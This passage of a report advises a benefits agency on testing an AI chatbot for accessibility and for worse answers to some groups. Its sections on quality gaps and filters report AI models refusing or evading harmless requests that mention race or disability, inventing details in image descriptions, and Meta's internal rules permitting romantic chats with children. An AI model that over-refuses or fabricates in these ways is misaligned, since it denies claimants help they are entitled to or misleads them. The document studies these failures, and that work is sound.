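| Focus gets stuck in the chat window | 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (A) | Press Tab and Shift+Tab repeatedly, then try to leave with Escape or the close button |
| Focus stays on the page behind the chat | 2.4.3 Focus Order (A) | Open the chat by keyboard and check that focus moves inside it |
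| Buttons or the text box have no label | 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (A) | Visit each control with a screen reader and listen for what it does |
| Replies arrive silently | 4.1.3 Status Messages (AA) | Send a question and wait for the screen reader to read the reply, without moving focus |
| Streaming text interrupts speech | None written for it; 4.1.3 is the closest | Ask for a long answer and listen while typing another question |
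| The conversation times out | 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (A) | Leave a question half typed until the limit, then extend the session by keyboard |
| Signing in requires memory or a puzzle | 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (AA) | Sign in with a password manager and paste in the one-time code |
| Sign-up or an age check requires sight or fine movement | None for the whole process; 1.1.1, 2.1.1 and 4.1.2 cover parts of it | Complete it using only a keyboard and screen reader |

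A tester can mistake a well-designed window for a focus trap because it keeps keyboard focus inside it. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (Level A)* allows this as long as the user knows how to leave, usually by pressing Escape.

When a screen reader doesn't read out a chatbot's replies, it is usually because the page's code doesn't mark the chat history as a part of the page that changes. W3C's *Technique ARIA23* gives the chat history the role "log", which tells the screen reader to read out additions. Practitioners disagree about whether criterion 4.1.3 requires this. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* covers messages about the results of an action but excludes a list of search results, and a chatbot's reply resembles both. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *WCAG 2.0 AA success criteria for live chat* doubted that chat messages count, but *Technique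 ARIA23*, which is W3C's technique for meeting the criterion, uses a chat conversation as its first example. The agency doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because a reply that isn't read out is useless to a blind claimant whether or not the criterion applies.

Streamed replies, which many chatbots show a few words at a time, are harder to make accessible. If the page announces every fragment, the screen reader keeps interrupting itself. Testlio's *Usability & Accessibility* warns that users may think the system has frozen if the page announces nothing until the end. tianpan.co's *The Accessibility Gap in AI Interfaces Nobody Is Shipping Around* (2026) points out that WCAG has no criterion for streamed replies, and concludes that auditing an AI chat against WCAG can't give a meaningful result. That conclusion goes too far, since most of the table applies to any chat window.

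MUI, a library of ready-made interface parts, has a sensible way of announcing replies to screen-reader users. A hidden message announces once that the assistant is responding and once that the response is complete, and the code signals the screen reader to wait for the whole reply. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn about charts, describes a chat in which each message is a heading, so screen-reader users can jump between messages instead of listening to the whole transcript. A blind co-author helped refine the design.

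W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* gives designers three main options for time limits. They can let people turn the limit off, let them lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or warn them and give them at least 20 seconds to extend it with a simple action.

The sign-in criterion has two large gaps. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)*, a site may still ask people to pick out pictures of cars, though W3C advises against it. Criterion 1.1.1 separately requires an alternative for people who can't see such a puzzle. The sign-in criterion also covers only existing accounts, so it doesn't apply to creating an account or to an age check during sign-up. An age check that asks users to photograph their face inside an outline could stop someone who can't see the outline, even if its buttons are perfectly labelled.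 The agency can avoid most of these barriers by answering general questions without an account.

### Speech recognition that doesn't understand the speaker

A voice assistant can help people who find typing difficult, but only if it recognizes what they say. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five types of stuttering: blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. Speech recognition often treats these as noise, and *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) describes misrecognized words and cut-off sentences as common results. For example, a claimant who blocks on the word "housing" might fall silent for two seconds. If the software treats the silence as the end of the question, the assistant answers before the claimant has finished asking.

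Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders caused by problems with the nerves and muscles that control speech. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the rate often exceeded 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe dysarthria. At 30%, a system would make about three errors in the ten-word question "When do I have to appeal my housing benefit decision?" Adapting a system to the individual speaker cut errors by about 37% in one earlier study. The same improvement would bring a rate of 60% down to about 38%, which is still too high to rely on.

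Newer systems may do better, but the rate also doesn't show which words were lost, and that matters most to the claimant. Losing "housing" could produce the wrong deadline, unlike losing a harmless word such as "do". *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on stuttered speech and surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech-language pathologists. It found that current research directions diverge from the needs those people described.

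WCAG sets no minimum accuracy for speech recognition, so the agency needs its own test. People who stutter or have dysarthria could ask real questions while the team counts how many get the right answer and how many attempts they need. Two design changes would help even without a better recogniser: a button for speakers to press when they have finished, and a chance to correct the recognised question before the assistant answers it.

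Some people who have difficulty speaking also have difficulty typing. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) reports interviews about aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. One participant had numbness in his right hand, and the mother of another said he sent emojis instead of typing. People who have difficulty typing may need buttons with a few likely questions, or a quick way to reach an adviser.

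### Descriptions that a blind person can't check

Chatbots also remove barriers, and some of the best evidence comes from blind people who use them to get descriptions of camera images. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o, which worked much like the commercial apps Seeing AI and Be My AI. They used it 551 times over two weeks in late 2024. One participant used it to keep watch on a guide dog while exercising, and another to prepare for a house move. Their average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5, compared with 2.76 in the team's earlier study of an older image-captioning model.

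The app's first description of a photograph contained no invented details 91.8% of the time. It was much less reliable on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of replies contained at least one invented detail. The mistakes were often hard to notice, such as a wrong address or a dose of 200mg instead of 100mg. Participants still rated their trust in the app at an average of 3.76 out of 5.

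It was also inconsistent with private information, refusing to read names and addresses on some people's letters but reading out salary details for others. All the participants had used such apps before, so beginners might have done worse. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But people may be less likely to check for mistakes when there are fewer of them, and checking is still difficult.

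The 15 blind and low-vision people in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) described checking AI image descriptions by retaking photographs, comparing several tools or asking someone else. Retaking the photograph may repeat the error, and asking someone else gives up the independence the app was supposed to provide. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) mentions a more promising approach from earlier research, in which exploring an image by touch made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than listening to a caption did.

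A claimant might photograph a decision letter and ask the assistant for the appeal deadline. If the assistant gets one digit wrong, she could lose her chance to appeal, and she would have no reason to suspect the error. Since the agency wrote the letter, it should offer her the original text instead of having a model read a photograph of it.

Written instructions can depend on sight too. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a user told ChatGPT that they were blind and asked for screen-reader instructions for sharing an Excel document. The reply included "click the green button." A sighted person can see immediately when a button isn't there, but blind participants had to search the interface item by item to find out that an instruction was wrong. WCAG criterion 1.3.3, Sensory Characteristics (Level A), prohibits instructions that rely only on features such as colour, shape or position.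 The agency can test for this by searching sample replies for colour names and words like "below".

A chart in a reply falls under criterion 1.1.1, Non-text Content (A), and needs text that serves the same purpose. "Chart of benefit rates" isn't enough if the reader needs the rates. To test a text alternative, the team can give it to someone who hasn't seen the chart and ask them for the figures. Code should appear as text that a screen reader can read line by line, not as a picture. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a separate "accessible view" for its replies, according to *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a study of 16 screen-reader users.

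Explicit instructions can make a model's output much more accessible. When Amado-Salvatierra asked a model for educational materials with an ordinary prompt, the materials averaged 24.2% on a scoring guide based on WCAG. Adding explicit accessibility criteria to the prompt raised the average to 96.7%. The trial was small, with one model, one rater and one item of each type per condition, but the agency could quickly try adding such criteria to its system prompt. The paper also cites a study that found accessibility problems in 74 of 88 websites generated by ChatGPT, so a team that uses AI to write its chat window should test that code as it would any other.

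### Long replies and figures of speech

An assistant can meet WCAG level AA and still use language that some claimants can't understand. For example, "Don't let the clock run out on your appeal" could confuse someone who takes words literally. WCAG's criteria on idioms (3.1.3) and reading level (3.1.5) are level AAA, which most policies don't require.

In its *Self Assessment Checklist*, MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, asks whether every chatbot message is necessary, uses literal language and avoids jargon. The checklist is part of a playbook from 2021, when staff wrote most chatbots' messages in advance and could check each one. A generative assistant produces new wording every time, so an agency using one has to put these rules in the assistant's instructions and then check a sample of replies with people who have cognitive disabilities.

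Simpler wording doesn't remove every barrier. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 older people with cognitive impairment, interviewing 31 of them and learning about the other 14 from doctors and relatives. The older people used products such as medical question-answering assistants, memory training tools and companion chatbots. Some valued step-by-step help. One had found his medicine after an assistant asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before.

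But the same kinds of safeguards frustrated many people with mild impairment. One app required a second person's face scan before a user could change the time of a reminder. One participant, tired of being told to consult his family, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another said the accessibility features had become barriers, because tasks she could once do alone now needed many steps and other people's involvement.

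People with severe impairment seemed to have fewer complaints, but Meng and colleagues warn against treating this as success. These people may have found it harder to object, and their carers had often taken over the difficult steps. A low number of complaints therefore gives the agency only weak evidence that the assistant works for this group.

### Conflicting needs and adjustable settings

Someone with a poor memory may want one sentence at a time, but anyone deciding whether to claim needs to know the exceptions. A good short reply about the savings rule would be "Savings above £10,000 usually stop you claiming. Injury compensation can be an exception." The assistant can offer more details on request, but the short reply must include anything that could change the answer.

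Time limits create a conflict between accessibility and safety. Clearing the conversation after five minutes protects a woman whose partner picks up their shared tablet, but it deletes the work of someone who types slowly. A warning with a simple way to continue gives the slow typist more time, and a button that clears everything immediately lets the woman remove the conversation before she has to put the tablet down.

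Settings work well when people's needs conflict only over how the assistant presents the same information. One person can have large text and slow speech without affecting anyone else. MITRE's checklist includes both, along with volume and colour. The agency could add settings for reply length and for how long the assistant waits when a user pauses while speaking.

A setting helps only people who know it exists and can reach it. The person who most needs shorter replies may be the least able to find the option in a menu, so the assistant should also shorten its replies when asked. Saving the choice may require an account, which adds the barriers of signing in. Needs can also change within a conversation as a person gets tired.

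Who controls the settings also matters, though no setting can correct a wrong image description. One participant's son had decided which features she could use. Some families may welcome this kind of help, but it would give an abusive partner a new form of control.

### What automated checks miss

Automated checkers are quick and good at finding missing labels or poor contrast, but they can contradict each other. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a research review, includes a comparison of early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Bard passed one checker, AChecker, but another, WAVE, found 26 problems in the code that describes Bard's controls to screen readers. ChatGPT failed AChecker, but WAVE found no problems of that kind.

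Many checkers also skip chat windows that a supplier has embedded in a page, according to Deacon. Even a checker that can scan the window has no replies to examine until someone asks a question. A checker can confirm that a button has a label, but not that the label makes sense. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes an experiment in which every test page passed some automated audits but still failed real users. The agency should run the checkers first, fix what they find, and save disabled participants' time for problems that software can't detect.

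### Running trials before the design is fixed

Trials can start before the agency has an assistant. MITRE's *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* recommends asking people which barriers they have met when doing the same task in other ways, and using their answers to list what a chatbot platform must support. Before it signs a contract, the agency could then put two or three suppliers' chat windows on a test page and invite disabled claimants to use them.

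Disability organisations can help with recruitment. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues worked with the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired in San Francisco, and *Say It My Way* (2026) recruited blind participants with help from the National Federation of the Blind. The agency should also look for beginners, people with more than one disability, and people who have given up on chatbots.

Participants should use their own devices and settings where possible. The team could ask them to open the assistant, find an appeal deadline, interrupt a long reply, return to an earlier answer, correct a misheard word and reach an adviser. It should then ask them what the deadline was, since someone can complete every step and still get the date wrong.

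Some people will need a different kind of session. Meng and colleagues used simple language, asked about one step at a time and let participants set the pace. They used carers' accounts as evidence of what a person did, but not of how the person felt. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) describes a trial with people with intellectual disabilities. Questionnaires and interviews were unsuitable for some participants, so the researchers examined how people interacted with the system instead. One person couldn't take part because the system required a keyboard.

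A small trial can find serious barriers but can't show that none remain. If a barrier affects a share p of screen-reader users, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants meets it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing with five participants gives a 67% chance of finding a barrier that affects one user in five, and testing with ten gives an 89% chance. Ten participants give only an 18% chance of finding a barrier that affects one user in fifty. Several small rounds of testing, with repairs between them, are usually more useful than one large trial at the end.

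Short sessions also miss problems that appear at home, when people are tired or in a hurry. Once the assistant is stable, the agency could ask a few participants to keep a two-week diary, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did.

### When a supplier provides the chat window

The agency will probably buy its chat window along with the model. Deacon argues that if a claimant can't use the window, the agency still has to deal with the complaint and any legal claim. WCAG allows a "statement of partial conformance" for third-party content that a site's owner can't control. But the agency chose its supplier, and even an honest statement doesn't help anyone reach the assistant.

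Before buying, the agency should test the chat window on a realistic copy of its own page, with its own colours, greeting and pop-ups. A supplier's demonstration page won't show whether the agency's cookie banner covers the chat button. Deacon recommends testing with at least two combinations of screen reader and browser, and repeating the tests after each supplier release.

A useful fault report lets the supplier reproduce the problem by giving the versions of the chat window, browser, operating system and screen reader, the steps taken, and what happened. *Ziva & WCAG accessibility complaints*, a customer's post on Zoom's developer forum, describes each fault, names a WCAG criterion and suggests a repair. The customer found that new text from the chatbot never reached the screen reader, and proposed a single change to the code to fix this.

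The contract should set a deadline for the supplier to fix a barrier and a notice period for changes to the chat window. It should also let the agency return to an earlier version if an update stops people from using the chatbot. The agency remains responsible for the parts it controls, including the wording of replies, the documents they link to and the handover to an adviser, which a supplier's accessibility report on an empty chat window can't cover.

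Repairs may still take months. Until they are finished, the agency needs to keep a telephone line and an accessible web page that give the same information as the chatbot, and link to both outside the chat window so that people who can't open it can find them.

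## Worse answers for some groups of users

A claimant who can open the chat, ask a question and hear the reply may still get a worse reply than other users. The assistant might misunderstand her dialect, apply another country's rules, or refuse a harmless question because she mentioned her disability. These are quality-of-service harms, and they are hard to notice because each person sees only their own answers.

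### Five ways bias gets in

*Echoes of AI Harms* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) describes five types of bias that enter at different points in an AI system's life. Bias here means a systematic distortion, which can arise without anyone being prejudiced. The examples come from the benefits assistant.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The data leaves out some groups or has too little about them | The model has seen little text in a claimant's dialect and misreads her question |
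| Measurement | Developers measure something by a poor substitute, or measure it differently across groups | The team counts a thumbs-up as a correct answer, but newcomers to the benefits system often approve wrong ones |
| Algorithmic | A choice about the model's design causes more errors for some groups | A small, cheap model handles common questions but muddles those about rare disabilities |
| Evaluation | The test cases don't resemble the users, or the score hides differences between them | Staff write all the test questions in fluent English |
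| Deployment | People use the system in a setting it wasn't designed for | A tool built for advisers, who caught its mistakes, starts answering claimants directly |

Several of these biases can affect the same answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that developers' data-cleaning filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Another study it cites found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on text closer to African American English. The shortage of African American English in the training data is representation bias, and the reward models' lower accuracy is a form of measurement bias, because the score stands in for quality.

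The agency can't repair either in a model it buys, but it has much more control over evaluation and deployment.

### ECHO: linking biases to harms

Tantalaki and colleagues built a method called ECHO to work out which harms people expect from each bias. They posted it in December 2025 and have since revised it. They tried its four steps on software for diagnosing disease and for hiring.

1. **Choose the stakeholders.** The researchers showed GPT-4 a list of people affected by a bank's loan software and asked for similar lists. They kept four stakeholders for each area: the patient or job applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the developer, and the healthcare institution or company.
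2. **Write the scenarios.** ChatGPT helped them write a short story for each bias in each area. In one, the makers of dental software test it only in city clinics with advanced X-ray equipment, so it misses tooth decay in images from older machines. Ten stories and four stakeholders made 40 combinations.
3. **Collect judgements.** The participants were 251 students at two universities in Thessaloniki, mostly aged 18 to 25 and studying computer science. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each read two scenarios and picked up to two harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' categories. GPT-4 answered the same questions.
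4. **Build the table.** Stakeholders go in the rows and biases in the columns. Each cell holds the harms that at least half the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half. A statistical test then looks for harms that respondents linked to one bias unusually often.

For patients, damage to health and well-being ranked first or tied for first under all five biases, reaching 80% for algorithmic bias. For job applicants, lost opportunities ranked first under every bias except algorithmic bias, where losing a service or benefit ranked slightly higher. These results are unsurprising, since a bad diagnosis harms health and a bad hiring tool makes people miss out on jobs.

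A product team needs to know whether different biases lead to different harms, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether answers varied between biases more than chance would explain. The differences were significant at the usual 5% level for only one of eight combinations of area and stakeholder, marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). For that group, 79% of respondents chose stereotyping for measurement bias, while alienation was the most common choice for evaluation bias.

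The researchers then relaxed the threshold to 10%, which added four combinations, and found 23 links between a bias and a harm. But the resulting five combinations contain 205 possible links, so about ten would pass by chance. One link, between deployment bias in hiring and "technology-facilitated violence", rests on one answer out of 18. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some participants chose this harm for stories with no violence in them.

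The results combine GPT-4's answers and the students' in the same totals, so they don't show where the model and the students disagreed. A team deciding whether to trust a model's list of harms would want to know that.

ECHO's results can't show what a bias causes, because the students only reported what they thought it would do and nobody observed actual patients or applicants. Each bias also appeared in only one story per area. For example, the story about deployment bias in diagnosis described a chatbot deciding alone who should get therapy. Respondents linked this bias to alienation, but they may have been reacting to the absence of a therapist rather than to deployment bias in general. The agency could still use the method to start a discussion, preferably with claimants instead of students.

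### Gaps by language and fluency

Direct measurements of chatbots' answers give firmer evidence. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge in many languages, are generally higher for European languages, lower for Asian languages and considerably lower for African languages.

New information may widen the gap. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) reports that after brief extra training on new facts, GPT-4o mini answered about 40% of questions correctly in English but only about 5% in Turkmen. The agency's assistant will look up new rules instead of learning them through training, so these figures don't apply directly, but they are a reason to repeat the tests in every language when a rule changes.

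A chatbot can also give an accurate answer about the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined questions that didn't name a country, on matters such as taxes, pensions and healthcare. Questions in Chinese often got answers based on China's institutions, while questions in English got American rules, comparisons between countries or general explanations. System prompts mainly turned general answers into answers about a single country, and language still influenced the answers. A Chinese speaker living in the agency's country could therefore get a confident explanation of a benefit she can't claim. The agency should test questions that don't name a country, because claimants rarely say which country they are in.

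People who write to a chatbot in a second language face a smaller gap in answer quality. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens produced English versions of real Chinese requests at different levels of fluency and gave a sample of them to 34 open-weight models. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary, spelling and how well it developed its ideas. A request that scored one point higher on one of these qualities was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better.

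The models tended to match a request's simple vocabulary or poor organisation in their replies, though they didn't copy its spelling or grammar mistakes. So someone who asks for help with an appeal letter because her English is weak may get a weaker letter.

Part of the gap could reflect what people said rather than how they said it, because a request that develops its ideas poorly may leave out information. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The scores also came from a language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human judges (a correlation of 0.55).

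### Dialect, education and disability

Early studies of dialect found that models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt stated their race, but judged people negatively when the models could infer their race only from dialect. Haq and Saldías tested two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, and found a different pattern.

Researchers asked language models, including Gemma and Qwen, to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Changing "White" to "Black" in the biography raised Gemma's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points. Changing the dialect did not cause a similar rise, and Qwen never refused.

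Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, the model avoided the task in some other way, such as by asking for the full prompt. The "Black" biography produced 630 of these evasions, compared with 116 for African American English and 95 for plain standard English. A team that searched only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have missed almost all of this gap.

The comparison between "Black" and "White" is strong evidence because only one word changed. The finding that prompts in dialect fare better than prompts that state an identity is less certain. The dialect prompts had no biography, so the biography could explain part of the difference. They were also artificial, and one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" but kept the rest of the task in standard English. People who speak the dialect might write quite differently.

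In February 2026, MIT News reported on a study in which chatbots gave less accurate answers, and refused to answer more often, when users had less formal education, were less fluent in English or came from outside the United States. The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which have all long since been replaced. It doesn't show that current models have the same gap, but it is a good reason to test them for it.

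*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared answers to 234 neutral questions with answers to 2,106 versions that each mentioned one of nine kinds of disability. Another model judged the answer to the disability version at least 5% worse in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o.

These percentages sound worse than they are. They don't show how often the answer to the disability question was better, and some answers would differ by 5% through chance alone. The questions in a pair also aren't equivalent, since "How can parents support children's education at home?" is easier to answer well than the same question about children with vision impairments. The specific mistakes are stronger evidence of worse answers. Llama 3.1 8B suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments and text-to-speech software for people with hearing impairments.

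### Filters that block harmless talk about identity

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it looks unsafe. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but also leads it to associate refusal with the harmless wording in them. Suppose the training data includes "I'm on disability benefits. How do I hide my wages from the agency?" The model might then also refuse a claimant who writes "I'm on disability benefits. How do I report my wages to the agency?" because most of the words are the same. The paper found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to such wording, in the model's internal representation, than those it accepted.

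Separate moderation filters, which check messages before or after the model processes them, have similar faults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services with five million queries and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to identify hate speech. The services blocked too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, including replies that argued against hatred, but missed hate speech in coded language. Making such a filter stricter would therefore silence more of the people it should protect and might still miss coded abuse.

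Filters can wrongly block different groups for different reasons. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) found that filters were more likely to flag disability-related content as self-harm or a health matter, and non-Christian content as violent or hateful. A claimant using the benefits assistant might write, "My condition is getting worse and I can't manage the form," and get a crisis helpline number instead of help with the form. Some claimants will be in danger, so the agency shouldn't simply turn the filter off. The assistant could offer both the helpline and help with the form.

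Rewriting a moderation policy may not be enough to stop a filter from misjudging reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four chat models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. None reliably agreed with annotators from those groups, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are old, but the result is still a reason to check whether a filter's decisions have improved, even when its explanations have.

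Filters from different suppliers also give different results for the same content. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a comparison of seven moderation systems whose results varied more for groups defined by education, interests or class than for those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. An agency serving people on low incomes should test a filter on the language its claimants use before buying it.

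### Testing with matched prompts

A matched-prompt test asks the same question twice and changes one feature of the person asking. The agency could compare these two:

- "I'm left-handed. When do I have to appeal my housing benefit decision?"
- "I'm deaf. When do I have to appeal my housing benefit decision?"

The first sentence of the left-handed version gives both prompts a personal detail and almost the same length. The correct deadline must also be the same for both people, which rules out questions about benefits that depend on disability. For dialects and second languages, people who use them should write the prompts, and somebody else should check that the meaning hasn't changed.

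Before running the test, the team writes down what a correct answer must contain. It should count an evasive reply as a failure, and mark the answers without seeing which version produced them. Suppose it tests 200 pairs and gets these invented results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 170 |
| Only the left-handed version correct | 18 |
| Only the deaf version correct | 6 |
| Both answers wrong | 6 |

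The assistant answers 188 questions correctly in the left-handed version (94%) and 176 in the deaf version (88%), a gap of six percentage points. Only the 24 pairs with different results help to show whether the gap is real. If deafness made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as the 18 to 6 observed would be about 2%. The team should therefore take the gap seriously.

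The team should then read the 18 failures. If most are evasions, the filter or the instructions may be the cause, and the agency can change both. If the assistant gives wrong dates, the team needs to check whether the assistant found the right guidance page. A team that tests 20 features should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level by chance, so it should repeat any worrying result with new questions.

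Matched prompts measure only the effect of the feature that changes between them. Real deaf claimants may ask different questions, and some will have a sign language as their first language, so the test can't replace trials with deaf claimants. The team has to decide how many people from each group to include as part of release testing.

### Why equal scores can hide harm

Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly for both deaf and hearing claimants. Of 300 questions from deaf claimants, 200 come from people fluent in written English, and the assistant gets 194 right (97%). The other 100 come from people whose first language is a sign language, and it gets 76 right. Overall, it gets 270 out of 300 right, or 90%, even though it gets almost a quarter of the second group's questions wrong.

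Two groups may get the same number of wrong answers, but one group's errors may be more serious. For example, a wrong appeal deadline can cost someone months of income, whereas a wrong office opening time wastes a morning. The agency should therefore compare serious errors between groups separately. It should also look at combinations of characteristics, such as disability and language, where it has enough data.

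Even a team that looks closely may find that it can't make everything equal. Imagine that the agency later builds the eligibility checker, which advises some people to apply. In group A, 50 of 100 people qualify, and in group B, 20 of 100 do. The checker finds 80% of those who qualify in each group and wrongly encourages 10% of those who don't:

| | Rightly told to apply | Wrongly told to apply | Share of "apply" advice that is right |
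|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Group B | 16 | 8 | 67% |

The error rates are identical, but the advice to apply is much less reliable for group B. The agency can't make both the error rates and the reliability of the advice equal across the groups unless the same share of each group qualifies or the checker never wrongly encourages anyone to apply.

The agency has to choose based on which error does more harm. A wrongful "no" does more damage than a wasted application, so the agency could reasonably prioritize finding eligible people in both groups and warn everyone that an application may fail.

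### Learning who the users are

To compare groups in real use, the agency needs to know which claimants belong to each one. Disability, ethnicity and religion are sensitive, and claimants may fear that disclosing them will affect their benefits. The agency could guess from names or writing styles instead of asking, but this would create a secret record that is often wrong. Removing names from the results may not protect privacy, because someone could still be identified if they were the only deaf Somali speaker in a town to use the assistant that week.

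Matched prompts avoid most of this problem before launch because the team invents the claimants. In trials with real people, the agency can ask volunteers about themselves, explain why, and let them decline. It should keep their answers separate from benefit records, delete them after the analysis, and publish no figures for very small groups.

The agency should also keep those answers out of the prompt. In Haq and Saldías's test, a single word about a person's race changed how often a model refused, so giving the assistant a profile of each volunteer could create the gap the agency is trying to measure.

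## What trust and safety work teaches about chatbots

Online platforms have spent about two decades trying to stop abuse without letting their filters block innocent people. Their trust and safety teams learned to study how abusers operate, write detailed rules, handle the most serious cases first, and accept reports and appeals. A chatbot team can borrow these practices but will need to change several of them, because a chatbot writes the content itself and talks to one person at a time.

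### Actors, behaviour and content

Platforms often analyse abuse by asking who is responsible, how they operate and what they post. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) applies these questions to disinformation campaigns. In September 2014, for example, a group of Twitter accounts reported a chemical accident in Louisiana that never happened. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. Investigators later found that the accounts had coordinated their posts to give the impression of a local panic. Platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that a Russian troll farm had run the accounts.

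Separating the questions lets a platform act on whichever one it can answer. In 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts, so it didn't have to decide whether their posts were true.

The same approach works for some abuse of a chatbot. A fraudster who wants to imitate the benefits assistant might ask it hundreds of ordinary questions to collect its phrasing. Each question would pass a content filter, but hundreds from one connection overnight would look suspicious. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human reviewers to look for behaviour that suggests misuse.

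The abusive partner from the agency's table would pass all these checks, because he only has to open one saved conversation. The agency can't detect him, so it has to change how the assistant saves conversations.

In the Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, Stamos (2026) points out that with generative AI the actor may be the system itself. Nobody intends harm when the assistant gives a wrong deadline, so looking for a culprit won't help. The team can still examine the assistant's behaviour, such as whether it answers without checking the date on its source.

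### Why a written rule is a design decision

Platforms write long rules with examples and borderline cases so that different moderators reach the same decision. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) call chatbot policies "paper-thin". They note that Meta's public standards for Facebook and Instagram run to roughly 80 pages, while its use policy for Meta AI runs to just over three. Both sit on the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its content decisions.

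However, public policies may not show everything. Meta also had more than 200 pages of internal rules for its chatbots, which Reuters revealed in August 2025. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters report. The rules defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

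Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but permitted compliments on a child's attractiveness. Meta removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were errors and conflicted with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

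Moderators on a social network use a rule like this to decide which posts to remove, but in a chatbot the rule helps determine what the product will write. Meta's staff marked flirtation with a child as acceptable, so a chatbot that flirted with a child would have been working as specified, and testers who checked its replies against the rules would have passed it. The agency therefore needs to examine its rules for harm before it uses them to judge the assistant's answers.

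Approval by several departments wasn't enough to catch the problem. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on experience in TikTok's safety teams to recommend that child development experts help design AI for minors, instead of only testing it later. But experts need enough authority to change the product. According to internal documents filed in a New Mexico court case and described in LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

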